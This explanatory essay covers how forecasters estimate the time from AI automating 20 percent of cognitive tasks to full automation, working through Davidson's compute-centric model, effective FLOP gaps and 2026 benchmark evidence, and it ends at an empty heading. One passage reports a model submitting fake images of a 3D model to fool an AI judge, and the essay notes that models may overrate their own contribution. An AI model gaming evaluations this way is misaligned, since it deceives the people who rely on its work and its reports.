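# Estimating the time from partial to full AI automation to extend early-milestone forecasts

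## What an automation interval is and where the idea comes from

An automation interval is the calendar time between two stages in the development of artificial intelligence (AI): the stage at which AI could do some stated part of human cognitive work, and the later stage at which it could do practically all of it. Forecasters use automation intervals to extend a forecast. They first date the partial stage, the early milestone, and then add an estimate of how long the rest will take:

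date of full automation = date of early milestone + automation interval

Full automation here means AI that could readily automate about 100 percent of cognitive tasks, even if no one has used it that way yet. The early milestone can be any lower level. The best-known choice, 20 percent of cognitive tasks weighted by their economic value, comes from Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). His median estimate of the time from 20 to 100 percent was about three years. A forecaster who expects the 20 percent milestone in 2030 and uses Davidson's median would therefore put full automation in about 2033. It is hard to settle whether the three-year estimate can be used in other forecasts, because it came from a single model that also produced its own dates.

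### Why start with the early milestone

Forecasters can compare a partial milestone with existing systems, whereas full automation is far beyond anything observed. They can also find out fairly soon if a near date was wrong. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, whose earlier work underlies Davidson's, published forecasts of AI progress for the coming year. A month later she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her numbers for software engineering already felt much too conservative. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports a similar correction for the "Automated Coder" milestone, meaning AI for which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Within three months, one of the group's forecasters moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028.

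Someone who forecasts only the end point gets no such corrections along the way. A writer for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made roughly this complaint about the AI company Anthropic, which had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. The writer put the chance of this at about 6 percent, gave Anthropic some credit for making the prediction, and wished the company had also predicted what would happen before then.

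However, forecasts of near milestones are sensitive to how the milestone is defined. Cotra has pointed out, again on Planned Obsolescence, that a forecaster who expects powerful AI within a few years can double or triple their median time to the milestone by changing its definition. Two people who predict "partial automation" in 2029 may have very different systems in mind, in which case the same interval cannot be right for both.

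### Effective compute and orders of magnitude

Davidson's three-year figure is based on measuring progress by the computation used to train an AI system. Developers count this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. A raw count understates progress because researchers keep finding algorithms that reach the same result with fewer operations. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying the number of physical operations by the efficiency of the algorithms that use them. Davidson measures that efficiency relative to the algorithms of 2020.

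Suppose a company uses 10^26 operations for its largest training run, with algorithms ten times as efficient as those of 2020. The run counts as 10^27 effective FLOP. For the next run, the company uses three times as many operations, and its researchers make the algorithms a little over three times as efficient. Effective compute grows tenfold, to 10^28 FLOP, which is an increase of one order of magnitude (OOM). Using ten times as many operations with the same algorithms would have produced the same increase.

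A training requirement is the amount of effective compute, measured on this same scale, that would be enough to train AI with a given ability. Davidson's best guess is 10^32 for AI that can perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks and 10^36 for AI that can perform all of them. The company in the example would have to climb four OOMs to reach the 20 percent level and another four to reach full automation. Davidson calls the 10,000-fold difference between the two requirements the effective FLOP gap. The company would need four years to cross it at one OOM a year, or two years at two OOMs a year.

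This is a strong simplification. It places every present and future AI system on a single scale, and treats each new idea as equivalent to running 2020 methods with more compute. Davidson lists the framework's omission of data and training environments among its limitations.

### The biological anchors report

The approach goes back to a draft report that Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy in 2020. She asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose many copies would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. In its guide to the report, the research institute Epoch AI splits her argument into a requirement and a budget. To estimate the requirement, Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and derived six estimates, the "biological anchors", of the computation needed to train something comparable.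 They range from the computation done by one human brain up to the age of 32 (about 10^28 FLOP after her adjustments) to that done by all nervous systems since the first neurons evolved (about 10^41 FLOP). She divided 90 percent of her probability among the anchors and kept 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were far too low. To estimate the budget, she extrapolated the efficiency of algorithms, the price of computation and the willingness to spend on training. Combining the requirement and the budget gave a median date of about 2050.

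In the post that released the work, *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra called her quantitative estimates "very much in flux", and one of them proved far too low. Cotra and Davidson both expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it has been growing about 10.7-fold, according to Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Most of the difference came from algorithms, whose efficiency tripled every year instead of rising by about 30 percent as forecast.

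Cotra's method has held up better than the date it produced. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic, had expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant, but Astral Codex Ten judged that none had by early 2026. The blogger Nostalgebraist had objected that the model looked elaborate but its result depended on one or two numbers that Cotra had guessed. He was thinking mainly of the falling price of computation, but his general point was right, and it is a reason to be cautious about any interval that comes from a model of this kind.

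### Davidson's 20 percent starting point

Cotra forecast a single end point. Her calculation assumes that algorithms, prices and budgets follow their trends regardless of what AI can already do, so less capable AI does not bring the end point closer. Davidson wanted to include how AI contributes to its own development, so he had to specify what AI can do before it can do everything. The 20 percent level gave him a second fixed point on the scale.

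It also gave him a different question. In Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, "takeoff" means the passage from human-level AI to something far beyond it. Davidson thought that the bigger disagreement lay earlier, in the time between AI that is below human level but already hugely important to the economy and AI that matches people at everything. Hence his version: once AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, how much longer until it could automate 100 percent? ("Readily" means, in short, profitably and within a year of serious effort.)

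He estimates the time by dividing the effective FLOP gap by the average yearly growth, in OOMs, of the effective compute in the largest training run, which gives a rough answer. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a slide deck on the framework, gives a simple example in which a gap of 3.5 OOMs closes at 1.3 OOMs a year, taking about three years. In its aggressive case, a gap of one OOM closes at two OOMs a year, taking six months. In its conservative case, a gap of eight OOMs closes at half an OOM a year, taking sixteen years.

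For the report itself, Davidson settled on a gap of 4 OOMs, with anything from about one to eight plausible. He estimated how quickly it would be crossed using his Full Takeoff Model, a simulation of investment, hardware, software and automation in which AI accelerates research as it takes over more of the tasks. Across 10,000 runs with varied inputs, the median interval was 2.9 years, the 10th percentile 0.8 and the 90th 12.5. The 4 OOMs and the three years, which people often quote together, come from different calculations. With the gap at 4 OOMs and every other input at its best guess, the model gives an interval of about five years, and the median gap across the varied runs was 3.3 OOMs.

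Because of that spread, the basic sum would leave almost twelve years between the 10th and 90th percentiles for full automation, even if a forecaster knew the exact year of the 20 percent milestone.

### Taking the interval out of its model

There is a reasonable case for using Davidson's interval but not his dates. His median for full automation was 2043, but according to Astral Codex Ten, the model gave 2030 when John Crox reran it with Epoch AI's newer figures for the growth of compute and algorithms. A forecaster with newer evidence about the early milestone might reasonably prefer it to the dates from a 2023 simulation. Astral Codex Ten's review of Davidson's report at the time gave another reason. The reviewer suspected that forecasters adjust their inputs, perhaps without noticing, until the date of human-level AI matches what people around them already believe. The reviewer was less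 suspicious of the interval because there was no prevailing opinion about it to match.

In the Full Takeoff Model, however, the interval is an output. Each run calculates the date of the early milestone, the date of full automation and the time between them from the same inputs, so an input that changes the dates generally changes the interval too. Davidson repeated the analysis with a lower training requirement for full automation, centred on about 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36. The median date came forward by almost ten years, from 2043 to 2033, and the median interval shrank from 2.9 years to 1.7. He gives two reasons for the link. First, if full automation requires little training compute, the compute gap between the early milestone and full automation cannot be very large. Second, if full automation arrives early, the largest training run still uses only a small fraction of the world's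 AI chips when the interval begins, so developers can close much of the gap by using more of them.

An earlier date for the 20 percent milestone doesn't always go with a shorter interval. Davidson also found that widening the gap while holding the requirement for full automation fixed makes the 20 percent milestone come sooner and the interval longer. (Full automation comes sooner too, because AI starts helping with research earlier.) Someone who knows only that a forecaster expects the 20 percent milestone in 2028 therefore can't tell which interval to add. If the forecaster thinks AI in general is easier to build than Davidson supposed, the interval should be shorter than his. If the forecaster thinks a fifth of cognitive work happens to be unusually easy to automate, it should be longer.

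The interval also depends on conditions when it begins. Davidson assumed a "wake-up", when investors and governments grasp what AI is worth and spending jumps. He guessed this would happen around 2034. In 2023, Astral Codex Ten already thought that was far too late. If much of the jump comes before the early milestone, less of it remains to help close the gap, and the interval lengthens. Faster algorithmic progress shortens the interval. Without any help from AI, a gap of 4 OOMs takes about seven years at 3.6-fold growth a year and about four at 10.7-fold. It is not obvious which effect is larger.

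A smaller problem is that the percentiles cover only the runs that reach full automation before 2100, and at least a tenth of the runs do not. Anyone who adds 2.9 years to another forecast is therefore assuming that full automation arrives before 2100. They are also assuming that investment, chips and AI's share of research will be much as they are in Davidson's runs at the chosen early date. This second assumption may be defensible, but it needs a separate argument.

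### Where other intervals come from

Davidson's interval is one of several that researchers simulate from compute. They set requirements in terms of effective compute, then use a model of inputs and feedback to calculate how many years it takes to meet them. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, takes a similar approach with a much smaller model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). This model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model, and estimates when AI research and development will be almost fully automated, a narrower target than the automation of all cognitive work.

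Other forecasts define the interval by milestones within AI research. The AI Futures Project's interval runs from the Automated Coder, through AI that can replace the best human researchers, to AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. This approach overlaps with the compute models, since the group also runs simulations, but its interval starts with a change inside one industry, which has no fixed equivalent as a percentage of the world's cognitive work.

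The remaining family doesn't use a model of AI development. Its intervals come from asking people for two dates and comparing the answers, or from the history of earlier technologies. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* starts from personal computers, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being in use at most jobs. AI has so far spread faster by nearly every measure, so the post uses ten years as a naive median for AI. That figure measures how long people take to adopt an existing capability, but the basic sum requires the time until the capability exists.

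## Choosing the two milestones and telling whether the first has been reached

Davidson defines both milestones by what AI could do, regardless of how people are using it. He considered measuring the years between world output growing at 5 percent a year and growing at 30 percent. That would have been much easier to observe, and forecasters would have had little to dispute, because governments already publish growth figures. But bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy could hold growth down for years after AI had become extremely capable. Davidson wanted to track capability, so he used the share of cognitive tasks that AI could take over, accepting that this share would be hard to measure.

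### Why 20 percent

Davidson calls the choice of 20 percent "fairly arbitrary". He rejected 5 percent because one or two isolated successes could reach it. Self-driving vehicles, for instance, would take over a good deal of paid work but would be weak evidence of how soon AI could do the rest. He rejected 50 percent because AI might by then already be transforming the economy, the change forecasters hope to see coming. In his simulation, the "wake-up" in investment happens at a lower level, once AI could readily automate 6 percent of tasks.

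Later evidence reduces the worry about isolated successes. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), a group at MIT FutureTech, asked whether AI improves in "crashing waves", sudden surges over small sets of tasks, or in a "rising tide" across many tasks. They drew more than 3,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what each occupation involves, and collected over 17,000 evaluations from people who do those jobs. They found little evidence of crashing waves. If the same is true of work that doesn't consist of text, a 10 percent milestone would be about as informative as a 20 percent one, and forecasters could check it sooner. But they would need a longer interval, because Davidson's median of 2.9 years starts at 20 percent.

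### Which tasks count, and for how much

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of someone's work that they could in principle do remotely, or that their brain does. This includes nearly all office work and a surprising amount of manual work. For a plumber, working out why a joint is leaking is a cognitive task, but tightening it is not. Tests of AI seldom include the cognitive parts of manual work, so a score on office tasks covers only part of what the 20 percent refers to.

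Each task counts in proportion to its economic value in 2020. An AI that could do a tenth of all tasks by number, most of them poorly paid, would score well under 10 percent. Fixing the year matters because tasks usually get cheaper once machines do them, while spending shifts towards the tasks people still have to do. Economists call this the Baumol effect. If tasks were weighted by current prices, AI could automate a fifth of the work done in 2020 but appear to account for much less, because it had made that work cheap.

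The same problem arises with the list of tasks. Suppose AI can now do $20 worth of every $100 of cognitive work done in 2020. The people it frees take up new work worth $25, none of which AI can do. AI can now do 20 percent of the 2020 list but only 16 percent of the current one, which is worth $125. A forecaster who uses the current list will date the milestone later, perhaps by years if new work keeps appearing. Davidson mentions this as a weakness of his measure.

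New tasks are an even bigger problem for the end of the interval. AI could in principle automate every task on the 2020 list while millions of people worked on tasks that nobody did in 2020. Davidson clearly means something stronger, since he describes his end point as AI that could replace all human cognitive output. A fixed list therefore makes sense for the start of his interval, but the end has to include whatever tasks people are doing by then.

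In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho gives an example of how the list grows. Epoch staff prepare for podcast interviews by writing questions in advance. If AI came to write better questions than they do, their job would become understanding those questions well enough to ask good follow-ups during the recording. Ho thinks bottlenecks can keep shifting like this for surprisingly long, and that people often don't notice a bottleneck until they run into it. He concludes that forecasts that treat a job as just doing Y, and then estimate when AI can do Y, tend to be too early.

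In Davidson's model, the last tasks cause less delay because progress is so fast by then. In the median simulation, the efficiency of AI software doubles every 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, and every 0.2 years when it is one year away. So the choice between 95 and 100 percent would barely matter in the model, but it could matter a great deal if Ho is right about bottlenecks. Ho bases his argument on his own experience of one kind of job and offers it as a "strong opinion, loosely held". I still treat it as a reason to think the model's end point is a little early, since the model cannot add tasks that people discover along the way.

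### "Readily"

The word "readily" limits the count to tasks that AI could take over profitably and within a year of serious effort. A task that AI has done in a laboratory doesn't count if using the AI costs more than the worker's salary. A task that AI fails at in an afternoon's trial may still count, because organisations have a year to adapt their software and working practices.

Most tests of AI at work involve something much closer to an afternoon's effort. Ho spent between 30 and 60 minutes on each of three tasks from his own job: rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model, writing an article from data, and moving a finished article onto two publishing platforms. AI failed at all three. He expected it to have even odds of succeeding at the website by late 2027, at publishing by mid-2028, and at writing by late 2028 or early 2029. A company determined to automate its publishing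 might well do so sooner with purpose-built tools, and Davidson's definition would use that earlier date.

The one-year allowance also affects how far apart the milestones are. Companies often have to redesign a job before AI can take over part of it. If the redesign is difficult enough, AI may have to be nearly capable of doing all the world's work before a fifth of that work is worth handing over. Dating the early milestone by impressive but impractical demonstrations will therefore place it too early, and Davidson's interval will be too short when counted from that date.

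### Being able to do a task and having enough computers to do it everywhere

Davidson distinguishes between AI that can perform a task and AI that can automate it. If a single copy of an AI can prepare tax returns as well as an accountant, AI can perform the task. AI can automate the task only if there is also enough computing power to run a copy in place of every accountant. His headline interval uses automation, the stricter condition, at both ends.

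This makes little difference to the start because, in the simulations, a lack of computing power for running AI rarely holds automation back. Davidson's best guess is that by the time a developer has trained an AI that can perform every cognitive task, there will be enough computing power to run about ten trillion copies.

The difference matters more at the end, because full automation could arrive before anyone has trained an AI that performs every task at an ordinary running cost. With so much computing power available, developers can let a weaker AI think for longer or try many answers. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and choosing the best one improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson estimates that this could cut the training needed for full automation by one to three OOMs, or possibly more. Including it in his model brought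 his best-guess dates forward by about five years. A forecaster who takes "AI as good as people at everything" as the end point has therefore chosen a slightly later milestone than Davidson's.

### Why the interval is longer for AI research

Davidson also calculated the interval for software and hardware research and development (R&D) tasks alone, and it was longer. He then adjusted both results by judgement to allow for delays that the simulation omits and for the chance of a sudden jump in ability.

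| Percentile | Whole economy, simulated | AI R&D, simulated | Whole economy, Davidson's view | AI R&D, Davidson's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 1.6 years | 0.3 years | 1 year |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 4.3 years | 3 years | 5 years |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 14.6 years | 20 years | 25 years |

The interval is longer for research than for the whole economy because the simulations assume that AI research is, if anything, easier to automate than other work, which moves the start of the interval earlier by more than the end. By the time AI could automate 20 percent of the economy's tasks, it might already have automated 40 percent of those in research. Research must therefore have reached 20 percent earlier, when people were still doing most of the work of improving AI and each OOM of effective compute took years to gain. Full automation of research also comes before full automation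 of the economy, but by then AI is improving so quickly that the difference is small.

Forecasters can easily confuse automation of AI research with automation of the whole economy, because AI companies publish a lot about the first and much less is known about the second. Someone who sees that AI research has reached 20 percent automation, and adds the 2.9 years that Davidson found for the economy, will get a date that is about 1.4 years too early according to Davidson's simulations.

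### Capability and deployment

People may take years to use what AI can already do. Davidson expects AI's effects to lag behind its capabilities for most of the interval, mainly because people are cautious, although competition should limit the delays in strategically important fields. But he thinks much of the effect could arrive suddenly at the end, because AI well beyond human ability might remove the obstacles to its own use.

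Davidson thinks that the time from AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to world output until AI could overpower humanity might be many years shorter than his model gives for the corresponding capabilities, and that it is "plausibly negative". The early milestone could therefore appear in economic statistics after the event that the forecaster is trying to predict. Adding three years to the milestone's date would then give a badly wrong forecast.

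Disagreement about where AI stands now also centres on the relation between capability and use. GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry professionals on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations that took hundreds of experts to build. Yet Epoch AI pointed out in February 2026 that the economic effects of AI remained muted. Businesses may be slow to adopt AI, in which case the 20 percent milestone could already have passed with little sign in the statistics. Alternatively, the benchmark may overstate AI's capability.

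Epoch AI's researchers favour the second explanation. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) gives several reasons why benchmarks run ahead of real work: designers often set the difficulty by what earlier AI could do rather than by human performance, benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the test. I find this more convincing than slow adoption alone, because AI also does worse when researchers test it directly on ordinary work, and adoption doesn't affect those tests.

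Their own test consisted of tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored an average of 65 percent on the grading criteria. A month later, Hong (2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*) tested six models, including two newer ones, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. The models were therefore far above 20 percent when measured by partial credit, but had not reached it when the pass mark was an employee's work.

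### Ten trillion dollars a year

In economic terms, Davidson equates the 20 percent milestone with AI that could readily add about $10 trillion a year to world output. World output was about $100 trillion, and roughly half of it went to pay for human labour, so a fifth of that half is $10 trillion. The figure is somewhat too high in one respect, because some of that pay is for physical work.

The $10 trillion is what AI could add if people deployed it wherever doing so was profitable, so no one can read it directly from national accounts. Forecasters can, however, observe AI companies' revenue. In 2023 Davidson found estimates of the AI market ranging from $10 billion to $100 billion a year. He estimated that AI would have had to add about $500 billion to have automated even 1 percent of cognitive tasks, so he put the share under 1 percent.

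The same arithmetic applies to later revenue figures. Every $100 billion of yearly AI revenue is about 0.1 percent of 2023 world output and corresponds to 0.2 percent of cognitive tasks. Even $1 trillion, ten times the top of Davidson's range, would be only 1 percent of output and 2 percent of tasks, which by this measure is still far from the early milestone.

Revenue is a poor guide to capability, however, and mostly understates it. It includes only what customers have already chosen to buy, and it reflects the price of AI's work rather than the cost of the labour that AI could replace. If a company pays $150 to have AI do a job that used to cost $600, AI revenue rises by only a quarter of the old labour cost. Competition between AI companies widens this gap by lowering prices further. Some revenue comes from uses that replace no work, such as entertainment, but this is unlikely to offset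 these effects. Revenue is useful mainly as a check on claims that AI has already transformed the economy, and low revenue doesn't show that AI is unable to do so.

### Anthropic's automation index

The most detailed public figures on AI's share of research come from Anthropic. In September 2026 the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It measured AI's share of R&D on a scale from 0 to 5 that Epoch AI had proposed three months earlier.

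Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research into more than sixty specific tasks, such as watching a training run for faults, and rates how far AI had automated each one. O\*NET itself, the official catalogue of work across the economy, was too vague for this purpose. One of its entries for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe nearly everything they do.

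| Level | AI's part in the task | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Ranges from none to speeding up parts of work that a person drives and reviews | Under 10% |
| 3, "collaborates" | Does large pieces under close direction | 64% to 74% |
| 4, "leads" | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves the result | 26% |
| 5, "autonomous" | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | None |

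According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), the share of work that Claude leads rose from 1 percent in March to a quarter. So it seems at first sight that AI passed 20 percent of AI research in the middle of 2026.

Whether it really did depends on how much human work is left at each level. If a task counts as automated only when nobody is needed, the share is zero. But Davidson's definition applies to parts of a person's work as well as whole jobs, so it seems fairer to count the labour AI saves. Suppose people spend a fifth as long on the tasks Claude leads as they would without it. That alone would automate about 21 percent of the work (80 percent of 26 percent). If AI also saves a third of the time on the tasks where it collaborates, that adds at least another 21 points, bringing the total to about 42 percent. These savings are invented for illustration,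 but they show that the same published figures could put AI at zero, just past the milestone, or well beyond it.

The index has strengths as a measure of the 20 percent milestone. It describes work that people need, inside a company that has already reorganised around AI, so it comes close to the intended meaning of "readily". Anthropic also has enough computing power to use AI for this work at scale, with about 30,000 AI agents working on its main internal platform at any one time in August.

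The index is weaker on coverage. It covers work at one company in one industry, and that company employs some of the people who are best at getting results from AI. Its results can't be converted into a share of the world's cognitive tasks. It also measures how people and AI divide up the work, which isn't quite the same as what AI could do. A cautious company might keep people in charge of tasks that AI could handle alone, while a careless one might hand AI tasks that still need people in charge. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that AI companies have no common method, so readers can't compare Anthropic with its competitors.

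The ratings are another source of error. Epoch AI describes its scale as "quite subjective", and Anthropic relies on its own models for the evaluation. A model might overrate its own contribution or misjudge how much a researcher did away from the keyboard. Even perfect ratings would apply to a changing list of tasks. Epoch AI's researchers expect new tasks to appear and some old ones to become unnecessary; AI systems may have no need to write each other memos, for example. Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 and found similar changes already under way. According to its *Societal Impacts* page, AI was helping engineers succeed at work outside their usual expertise. Some of the work the index counts in 2026 may therefore be work that those people would never have attempted before.

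Outside inspection has not settled the matter. METR examined non-public data from Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Even with this access, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) said only that it was "plausible" that the models of 15 July had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated R&D. Forecasters who have only the published figures are unlikely to date a vaguer milestone more precisely.

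### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work and has a stricter pass mark. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 projects that freelancers had completed on the hiring platform Upwork. The projects span 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis, and half of the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. A project counts as automated only if a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

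When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026). In November Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and reported a score of 41.3 percent. On this measure AI passed 20 percent between July and November 2026.

Some of the rise came from the software around the models. In the July tests, a second AI agent checked each piece of work as a demanding client would, and sent it back until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. I see no reason to discount this part of the rise, because a business that made automation a priority would do the same, and the definition of "readily" allows for it. The costs were also reasonable, since the testers let Claude Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project and the projects were worth about $600 on average.

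Another advantage is that humans judge the work. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge instead, the scores were almost three times too high for GPT-5.5 and about two and a half times too high for Claude Opus 4.8. In one case GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the model itself. This is some reason to be careful with Anthropic's index too, although it is easier to decide who did a piece of work than whether the work is good.

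All-or-nothing scoring probably makes the index too low as an estimate of automated labour, because an animation with one serious flaw scores zero even if a freelancer could fix it in an hour. The index's limited coverage, however, raises the estimate. Freelance projects come with clear instructions and a definite end, but most jobs include a lot of work that can't be packaged this way, such as knowing what a colleague meant, noticing that a plan has gone wrong, or dealing with the same customer for years. The index also leaves out the thinking that goes into manual and face-to-face work.

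AI's overall share depends on how much of all cognitive work resembles these projects. If AI could do 41.3 percent of such work and nothing else, its share would be about 14 percent if such work made up a third of the value of all cognitive tasks, and about 21 percent if it made up half. Nobody knows the right fraction, and AI can certainly do some of the other work, so the 20 percent milestone could easily be in the past or a few years ahead.

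### Measures based on use

Anthropic also studies how people across the economy use Claude. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reported that 49 percent of jobs could use AI in at least a quarter of their tasks, up from 36 percent in early 2025. If every job and task counted equally, AI would have a part in at least 12 percent of all tasks.

That is closer to the economy-wide share Davidson had in mind than anything from inside an AI company. But AI can play a part in a task without coming close to automating it. In about half of the conversations in the study, people worked with Claude rather than handing the task over. The figure for jobs also gives well-paid and trivial tasks equal weight, and it comes from the customers of one company. The ratings by Mertens and colleagues avoid this last problem because they start from an official list of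 tasks, whether or not anyone uses AI for them. Of these measures, they are probably the closest in form to the 20 percent definition. But they cover only text tasks, which leaves out much of the economy, and a worker's opinion of an AI's answer can't show whether adopting the AI would be profitable.

### What happens to the final date

The basic calculation adds a fixed interval to the date of the first milestone, so dating that milestone two years too early makes the forecast for full automation two years too early as well.

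Suppose a forecaster takes the Remote Labor Index at face value and dates the 20 percent milestone to September 2026. Adding Davidson's median interval of 2.9 years puts full automation in the summer of 2029. A second forecaster thinks freelance projects are unusually easy to automate and expects the milestone in September 2029, which puts full automation in the summer of 2032. Both use the same interval, but their forecasts differ by three years, slightly more than the interval itself, because they disagree about what AI can do now.

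Forecasts from Anthropic's index need a different interval, the 4.3 years for R&D. If AI reached 20 percent of AI research in July 2026, adding that interval gives late 2030 for the full automation of research. Adding the economy's 2.9 years would give mid-2029, which would be close to the date from the Remote Labor Index only because the wrong interval was used.

A forecaster could avoid some of this by starting from a milestone anyone can check, such as an AI agent completing half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The forecaster would then know the start date to within a few months. But Davidson's interval doesn't begin there, so the forecaster would need a new estimate of how far that milestone is from full automation. Placing the milestone on the scale of effective compute would raise most of the same questions about which tasks it represents.

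## Estimating the gap in effective compute

The length of the interval depends heavily on how much harder the last cognitive tasks are to automate than the first fifth. Davidson estimates this difference, the effective FLOP gap, at 4 orders of magnitude, with a range of 1 to 8. He considers only one other input to his model, the training requirement for full automation, to be as important and as uncertain.

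Davidson explains the gap with a metaphor from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which human tasks form a landscape, with arithmetic in a valley and science on a mountain, and water rises as AI improves. In Davidson's version, a task's area is its economic value in 2020 and its height is the compute needed to train AI to do it. The gap is how far the water has to rise between covering a fifth of the land and covering all of it. No one has measured these compute requirements, so Davidson infers them from several kinds of indirect evidence, which he sets out most fully in his *Takeoff speeds report*.

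### The ceiling set by current AI

If AI hasn't yet reached the 20 percent milestone, the gap must be smaller than the distance from current AI to full automation. The largest training run in mid-2022 used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If full automation takes 10^36 FLOP, the gap could be at most almost 12 OOMs. Davidson thought that even 300 times as much compute would not get AI to 20 percent, which lowered the upper limit to about 9 OOMs.

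He also tried extrapolating from revenue. About every two years, the economic value of AI seemed to double and training runs grew by about one OOM. If AI in 2022 could have added $500 billion a year, or 1 percent of cognitive tasks, it would need more than four doublings to reach 20 percent. This put the milestone above 3 × 10^28 FLOP and the gap below about 7.5 OOMs.

The 10^36 figure is the weak point. Davidson took it from Cotra's biological anchors and added one OOM, because full automation is a higher bar than the transformative AI she had in mind. If the true requirement is 10^31, the ceiling is five OOMs lower. Davidson estimates a gap of 2 to 3 OOMs if full automation takes 10^30 FLOP, and 5 to 6 if it takes 10^38 or more.

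Later progress makes it hard to keep both the estimate of 10^36 effective FLOP for full automation and the 4-OOM gap between the 20 percent milestone and full automation. If algorithms tripled in efficiency each year between 2020 and 2022, and effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since then, the largest training run of late 2026 would use around 10^30 effective FLOP. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI at that level is only beginning to automate cognitive tasks, and the 20 percent milestone is still two OOMs away. But results on the Remote Labor Index suggest that AI may already be near or past that milestone.

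If AI is passing the 20 percent milestone now, at about 10^30, a gap of 4 OOMs puts full automation at 10^34. Keeping the requirement at 10^36 means the gap is 6 OOMs. Observing current AI can't tell us which is right, because it shows only where the gap starts.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and benchmark scores

Evidence from AI systems suggests a gap of about 5 OOMs. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 with about 300 times as much effective compute as GPT-2, a difference of 2.5 OOMs. Davidson, who had used both models, guessed that two more improvements of that size would take AI from automating a fifth of tasks to automating all of them.

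This depends on how large an improvement feels to someone using the models. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* applied the same test to GPT-4, which was about 2 OOMs beyond GPT-3. That improvement was perhaps smaller than the one from an AI that does a fifth of jobs to one that does them all, so the gap between partial and full automation is probably more than 2 OOMs.

Benchmarks allow a less subjective comparison. The researcher Lukas Finnveden extrapolated the scores of GPT models on a range of tests and found that the models would pass 90 percent on the first test about 4 to 5 OOMs before the last. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson reduces this to 3 OOMs by leaving out a text-completion test that closely resembles the models' training and allowing for newer training methods that get more from each OOM. He then adds 2 OOMs for work that the benchmarks don't cover, which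 brings the gap to 5 OOMs. He does this because people design benchmarks to be neither trivial nor hopeless for current AI, whereas real jobs vary much more.

He also compares two systems of similar size that learned in different ways. GPT-1 learned to predict text, using about 10^19 FLOP. AlphaStar learned to play the video game StarCraft II by reinforcement learning (trying actions and receiving rewards), using about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. If some jobs need AlphaStar's kind of training, automating them could take 4 OOMs more compute than automating jobs that a language model can do. This is partly why he considers a gap of 8 OOMs plausible. But developers now apply reinforcement learning to models that have already learned from text, so a comparison with a system trained from scratch probably overstates the extra compute needed.

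In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's work objects to using progress within one domain at all. AI overtook the best human players at Go while it was still very bad at many ordinary jobs. Davidson estimates that AI needed 1 to 3 OOMs to go from intermediate amateur to world champion, but this is little evidence of how much harder law or management is than Go. The reviewer would rely mainly on comparisons between domains, since the gap is a difference between easy and hard tasks. Davidson partly accepts this objection and treats the within-domain figures as too low.

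The Remote Labor Index shows the same problem with newer data. The best score rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about 13 months, during which effective compute would have grown by about 1.1 OOMs at its recent rate. At that pace of 35 percentage points per OOM, going from 20 to 100 percent would take only 2.3 OOMs. However, part of the rise came from better software around the models, and the remaining projects are presumably harder. The index also leaves out most kinds of work, so 2.3 OOMs is more useful as a low estimate than as a replacement for 5 OOMs.

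### Brain size and ability

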